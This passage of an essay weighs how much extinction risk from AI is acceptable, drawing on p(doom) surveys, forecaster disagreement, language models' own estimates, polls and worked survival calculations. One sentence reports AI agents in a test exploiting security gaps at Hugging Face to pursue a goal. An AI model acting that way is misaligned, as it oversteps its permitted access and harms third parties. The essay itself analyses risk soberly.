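Critics also point to a 2023 essay in *Time* in which Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large AI training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was proposing that states enforce a treaty, which is very different from an individual attacking a person. But a state that bombed another country's data centre without broad agreement would also be acting unilaterally, and might start a war.

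The critics are right that somebody who believes extinction is near may feel that anything is permitted. But this criticism also applies to the AI industry. *On AI Doom* observes that the suspect's actions were extreme but his beliefs were not far from those of many leading figures in AI, citing Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk. If the danger is real, keeping quiet about it would prevent voters from deciding whether to accept it. Forecasters can share their estimates and still reduce the risk of violence by explaining which lawful measures might help and why an attack would not, rather than leaving frightened listeners to work that out from a figure like "20%".

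## Which findings carry over to existential risk from AI

Almost all the evidence about choices under threat comes from people who were not building AI. They were volunteers in laboratories, patients, fire commanders, managers of failing companies and governments at war. Their situations differed from an AI developer's in ways that affect which findings apply:

| | Known odds? | Does the chooser bear the loss? | Practice with feedback? | Known effect of acting? | Reversible? |
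|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory gamblers | Yes | Yes, but it is tiny | Often | Yes | The next game starts afresh |
| Seriously ill patients | Roughly, from earlier patients | Yes | Doctors have it, patients don't | Roughly | Drugs often, surgery rarely |
| Fire commanders | Roughly, from experience | Partly, with crews and residents | Yes | Usually clear within minutes | Often, by pulling the crew out |
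| Failing companies | Partly | Partly, with lenders, staff and sometimes taxpayers | Some | Uncertain | Sometimes |
| Wartime governments | No | Partly, but soldiers and civilians bear most of it | Little | Often unknown | Rarely |
| AI developers | No | Yes, along with everybody else | Only with smaller failures | Disputed | Training can stop, but extinction is final |

Evidence that people make mistakes carries over to AI better than evidence that they choose well. Volunteers in the extinction game came close to an ideal strategy, but unlike AI developers, they knew the exact odds and had 20 practice rounds. Other volunteers largely ignored a fifteenfold difference between two risks when no option was safe, or spent too little on the greatest danger, even though the experimenters had told them the numbers. People are unlikely to do better when they have to guess the numbers. The main reason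 to doubt that these mistakes carry over is that the volunteers had little at stake, whereas a company can have experts study a decision for months.

The fire commanders' quick judgement doesn't carry over, because it came from years of experience with fires and nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe. Developers get feedback from smaller failures. In July 2026, according to the newsletter Big Technology, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to exploit security gaps at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while pursuing a goal in a test. Developers can learn about present models from such incidents, but a much more capable model could fail in a way they have never seen. The experiments on stress and time pressure also help little, because they found no consistent effect and companies usually have weeks to decide.

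An executive who gambles with extinction risks everyone's life, unlike a dying patient who accepts a dangerous treatment and risks only their own. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), compares the situation to the 2008 financial crisis, when bankers gambled mostly with other people's money. She adds that tech executives may overestimate how well their fortunes and bunkers would protect them.

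The research on companies applies most directly, because AI developers are companies. Managers who focus on a target they might miss tend to take more risk, so a developer that thinks mainly about staying ahead of its rivals may do the same. Wartime governments resemble AI developers on nearly every point in the table, and the Allies kept building an atomic bomb after learning that Germany had none. But writers pick wartime cases because they are memorable, so these cases are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

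The survival rule is arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on evidence about behaviour. Applying it requires values for q, r and a, and nobody has measured any of them for AI.

### Where the probabilities come from

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI (*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology, 2024, reposted October 2026). They ask how a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

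One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The result might change by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, but that is accurate enough to set a price. Similar cases are harder to choose for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock notes that someone estimating the chance of Greece leaving the euro could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these tells us whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

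Astronomers can calculate the probability of an asteroid impact from a theory, but nobody has such a theory for AI catastrophe. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, which a sceptic has no particular reason to share.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts as research or as a help to companies making private decisions. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom has to explain why, especially to those who lose by it, and that a guess is not enough. This is a good argument against treating 10% as a measurement, but a weaker one against restricting AI, because a government that lets companies expose everybody to an unknown danger also has to explain why.

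Superforecasters and AI experts disagree widely about the probability of extinction from AI. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) summarises a study in which 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-range questions, gave a median probability of 0.38% to extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%. Under the survival rule with an r of 50%, a typical superforecaster could accept an added risk of about 0.2%, and a typical AI expert about 1.5%.

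Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to questions about extinction, and nobody can check whether it does. Tetlock's method is to define an event, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that this does not work well when the event is everybody's death. Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI forecasters also estimate the chances of smaller AI disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people. People will be able to score those forecasts, but a good score is useful evidence about extinction only if small and large disasters have similar causes. The AI forecasters currently put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

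The best-known figure, 5%, is a median from surveys of AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) gave each participant one of three wordings of the extinction question. The 1,321 answers to the most general version averaged 16%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. One participant, Tim van Erven, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted taking part because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts rejects the criticism that only a handful of people answered these questions. At least 95% of respondents answered each of the two types of question that mentioned extinction. It is therefore unlikely that less worried respondents distorted the result by dropping out, but researchers who ignored the invitation may have thought differently.

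Each side also accuses the other of ignorance. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many machine-learning experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who know least are the least worried. This may be because learning about AI safety makes people worry, or because worried people read more about it. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* argues instead that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from.

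Even a well-founded low forecast might not justify leaving AI unregulated. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* pointed out that some optimists probably expect governments to restrict AI, so the risk without restrictions would be higher than they forecast.

### Reasoning without a reliable number

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers has tried to think about extinction risk from AI without first settling on a probability. Jacob Tsimerman, another medallist, left mathematical research for AI safety in 2026 and asked Gowers to advise a new institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he agreed because he didn't know how worried to be and thought the stakes were high enough that many people should try to find out.

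He describes the debate as layers. The bottom layer is the objections that occur to people immediately, the next is the usual replies, then the replies to those, and so on. When he spoke with Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main objection was that AI could want to kill people only if it had wants. He now places his old objections in the bottom layer and says that anyone who relies on such objections needs to answer the standard replies. He says he is far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position.

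Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This doesn't require knowing q, since only the size of the reduction matters, and mathematical research probably adds little danger of its own. But the 0.1 is as much a guess as any p(doom), so Narayanan and Kapoor could make the same objection to it.

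Their objection would show that the probability is unknown, not that it is low. An engineer has to test a bridge before putting its chance of collapse at 1%. If nobody has inspected it, a bus driver has no basis for 1% or for 50%, and the lack of proof that it will fall is a poor reason to drive across. Big Technology likewise calls the risk from AI completely unquantifiable but adds that it would be unwise to dismiss the fears.

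People can still choose sensibly by checking whether their decision changes within the range of estimates they find believable. Suppose q could be anything from 1% to 70% and an action removes half of it. If the action adds a risk of 0.1%, it is worth taking for any q in that range, and if it adds 60%, it is not worth taking for any of them. The uncertainty matters only for actions in between. For example, an action that adds 20% is worth taking only if q is above a third.

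### How estimates stand and move

The figures rest on judgement, so it matters how easily that judgement changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026, where the two researchers were also the moderator and the speaker. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, and afterwards took questions.

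About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them worked outside universities. Before the talk, the median answer for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. Afterwards it was between 60% and 80%. But the average rose only from about 51% to 57%, and 54 people did not change their answer.

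Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their confidence as a group also grew the most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, but ten people are too few to show a pattern.

Someone whose estimate of the danger rose from 50% to 70%, and who thought an action would halve that danger, could now accept an added risk of 54% instead of 33%. A one-hour event is a weak basis for such a change, even if a good argument is a proper reason to change one's mind. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Respondents were told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers were not forecasts of what will happen.

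Language models agree with one another about existential risk from AI much more than people do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the general question from the researchers' survey. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. If these were independent measurements, their average would be accurate to within about half a percentage point.

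The models are not independent, because they learned from much of the same text, which probably included the surveys. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. If the models all absorbed the same error, asking 241 of them is no better than asking one. Kauk warns that the models may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

Two results are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave similar estimates but higher upper limits. Kauk considers whether better models partly understand what they can do, but the study doesn't show this, and newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones.

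### Motives for high and low numbers

Forecasters may state a number for reasons other than believing it. Harford mentions attention and reputation, citing Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods worked poorly but who heavily advertised his successes. Big Technology notes that people who denounce AI companies can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. It says the warnings are probably not marketing for the companies themselves, because they encourage politicians to call for pauses and could spoil the companies' plans to sell shares.

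People also have reasons to give a low number. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one person recalls worrying that answering 65% in an earlier survey would seem weird when respected colleagues would probably say 10%. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) suggests that AI experts may play down risks they are helping to cause. Gowers admits that he avoided the subject for a long time because a high estimate would have brought duties he didn't want. He wondered whether he could look his baby grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years and didn't work hard to reduce it.

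A company that wants to build AI benefits if people think that careless rivals are likely to cause a catastrophe without its participation, and that its own models are unlikely to cause one. Its executives could therefore exaggerate q and understate a. Both distortions would strengthen the case for building, and a single p(doom) conceals the motive for them. That motive is a reason to ask for the two estimates separately and have somebody with nothing to gain check them, though it doesn't prove that either is wrong.

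### What people say they would accept

There is little direct evidence about how much extinction risk from AI people would accept. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses a closely related question. Its author considers it acceptable to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, at a relatively high probability of doom, after weighing other existential risks and the benefits of a pause. But only 21 readers answered the question about what "doom" means, and about 80% of them didn't count humanity's loss of power as doom.

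Larger polls measure views on policy rather than acceptable probabilities. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, just after Coxon's resignation. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, 48% wanted to pause development, and 31% wanted it to continue. About half of respondents in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain also favoured a pause, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

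In the same poll, 43% of Americans said they would accept falling behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would take risks to keep the lead, according to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from a Russian state outlet. The question didn't specify how large the risks were, so the answers don't show the most risk anyone would accept.

Support for a pause in AI development also depends on the question's wording. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of Americans backed an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will harm people on their own initiative, but generally want development slowed rather than stopped.

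There is some evidence that people who see more danger want more caution. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed 400 American voters and 120 AI experts. The voters considered existential risks more likely than the experts did, and preferred slower development. In the Politico poll, about 72% of voters on the left saw at least a moderate risk and 58% wanted a pause, compared with 61% and 44% on the right. Both surveys compare groups that differ in many other ways, such as whether they work in AI or which party they trust.

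*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) compares the same voters' beliefs about AI with their priorities. In a poll of 3,008 voters, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and rounding could account for the difference. Many people may tell a pollster that extinction is likely without believing it firmly enough to act on it.

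These polls mostly measure caution towards AI itself. They don't show whether people who expect a catastrophe would accept a dangerous attempt to prevent it, which is the kind of choice the survival rule describes.

### What errors cost

Suppose a government believes that q is 50%. It is considering a drastic measure, such as building superintelligence before a rival does, which it expects to remove half of the danger at an added risk of 20%. If it is right, humanity's chance of survival rises from 50% to 60%. If one of its estimates is wrong, the measure makes things worse:

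| True values | Survival without the measure | Survival with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the government believes | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| q is 10% | 90% | 76% | −14 points |
| r is 10% | 50% | 44% | −6 points |
| a is 40% | 50% | 45% | −5 points |

In the opposite error, the government believes that q is 10% when it is really 50%, so it rejects the measure and forgoes a gain of ten points. Assuming it is right about r and a, it should go ahead only if it is at least 58% confident that q is 50% and not 10%. Mandel makes a similar point about excessive precaution, which could lead a civilisation to give up a risky technology it would later have needed to survive.

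The effect of acting is at least as hard to estimate as the baseline risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a disaster, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. With practical safeguards, they gave only five risks a chance that high. The experts expected safeguards to help, but humanity could recover from most such disasters, and the counts don't show how much safeguards would reduce each risk.

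Combining an average q with an average r can also mislead, because both depend on how hard alignment is. Suppose the government thinks two possibilities are equally likely. If alignment is very hard, q is 90% and the measure removes only 5% of it. If alignment is manageable, q is 10% and the measure removes 80% of it. Calculated from the averages, the chance of survival rises from 50% to 57%. But the measure raises it only from 10% to about 12% in the hard case and lowers it from 90% to 78% in the manageable case, so the average chance of survival falls from 50% to 45%. Many pessimists about alignment believe that, as in this example, the danger is greatest where the measure helps least.

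A government that can wait for better evidence may be able to avoid both kinds of error. Suppose it is 60% confident that q is 50% over the next ten years, with the risk spread evenly across them, and otherwise thinks q is 10%. Acting now gives an average survival probability of 66.4%, barely above the 66% from never acting. If a year of research would reveal which estimate is right, waiting and then choosing gives almost 71%. Compared with acting now, waiting lowers survival by two points if the higher estimate is correct, but avoids a 14-point loss if the lower one is. This works only if the research produces that evidence within the year and the measure is still available afterwards. A country or company with rivals close behind may doubt that it will be.
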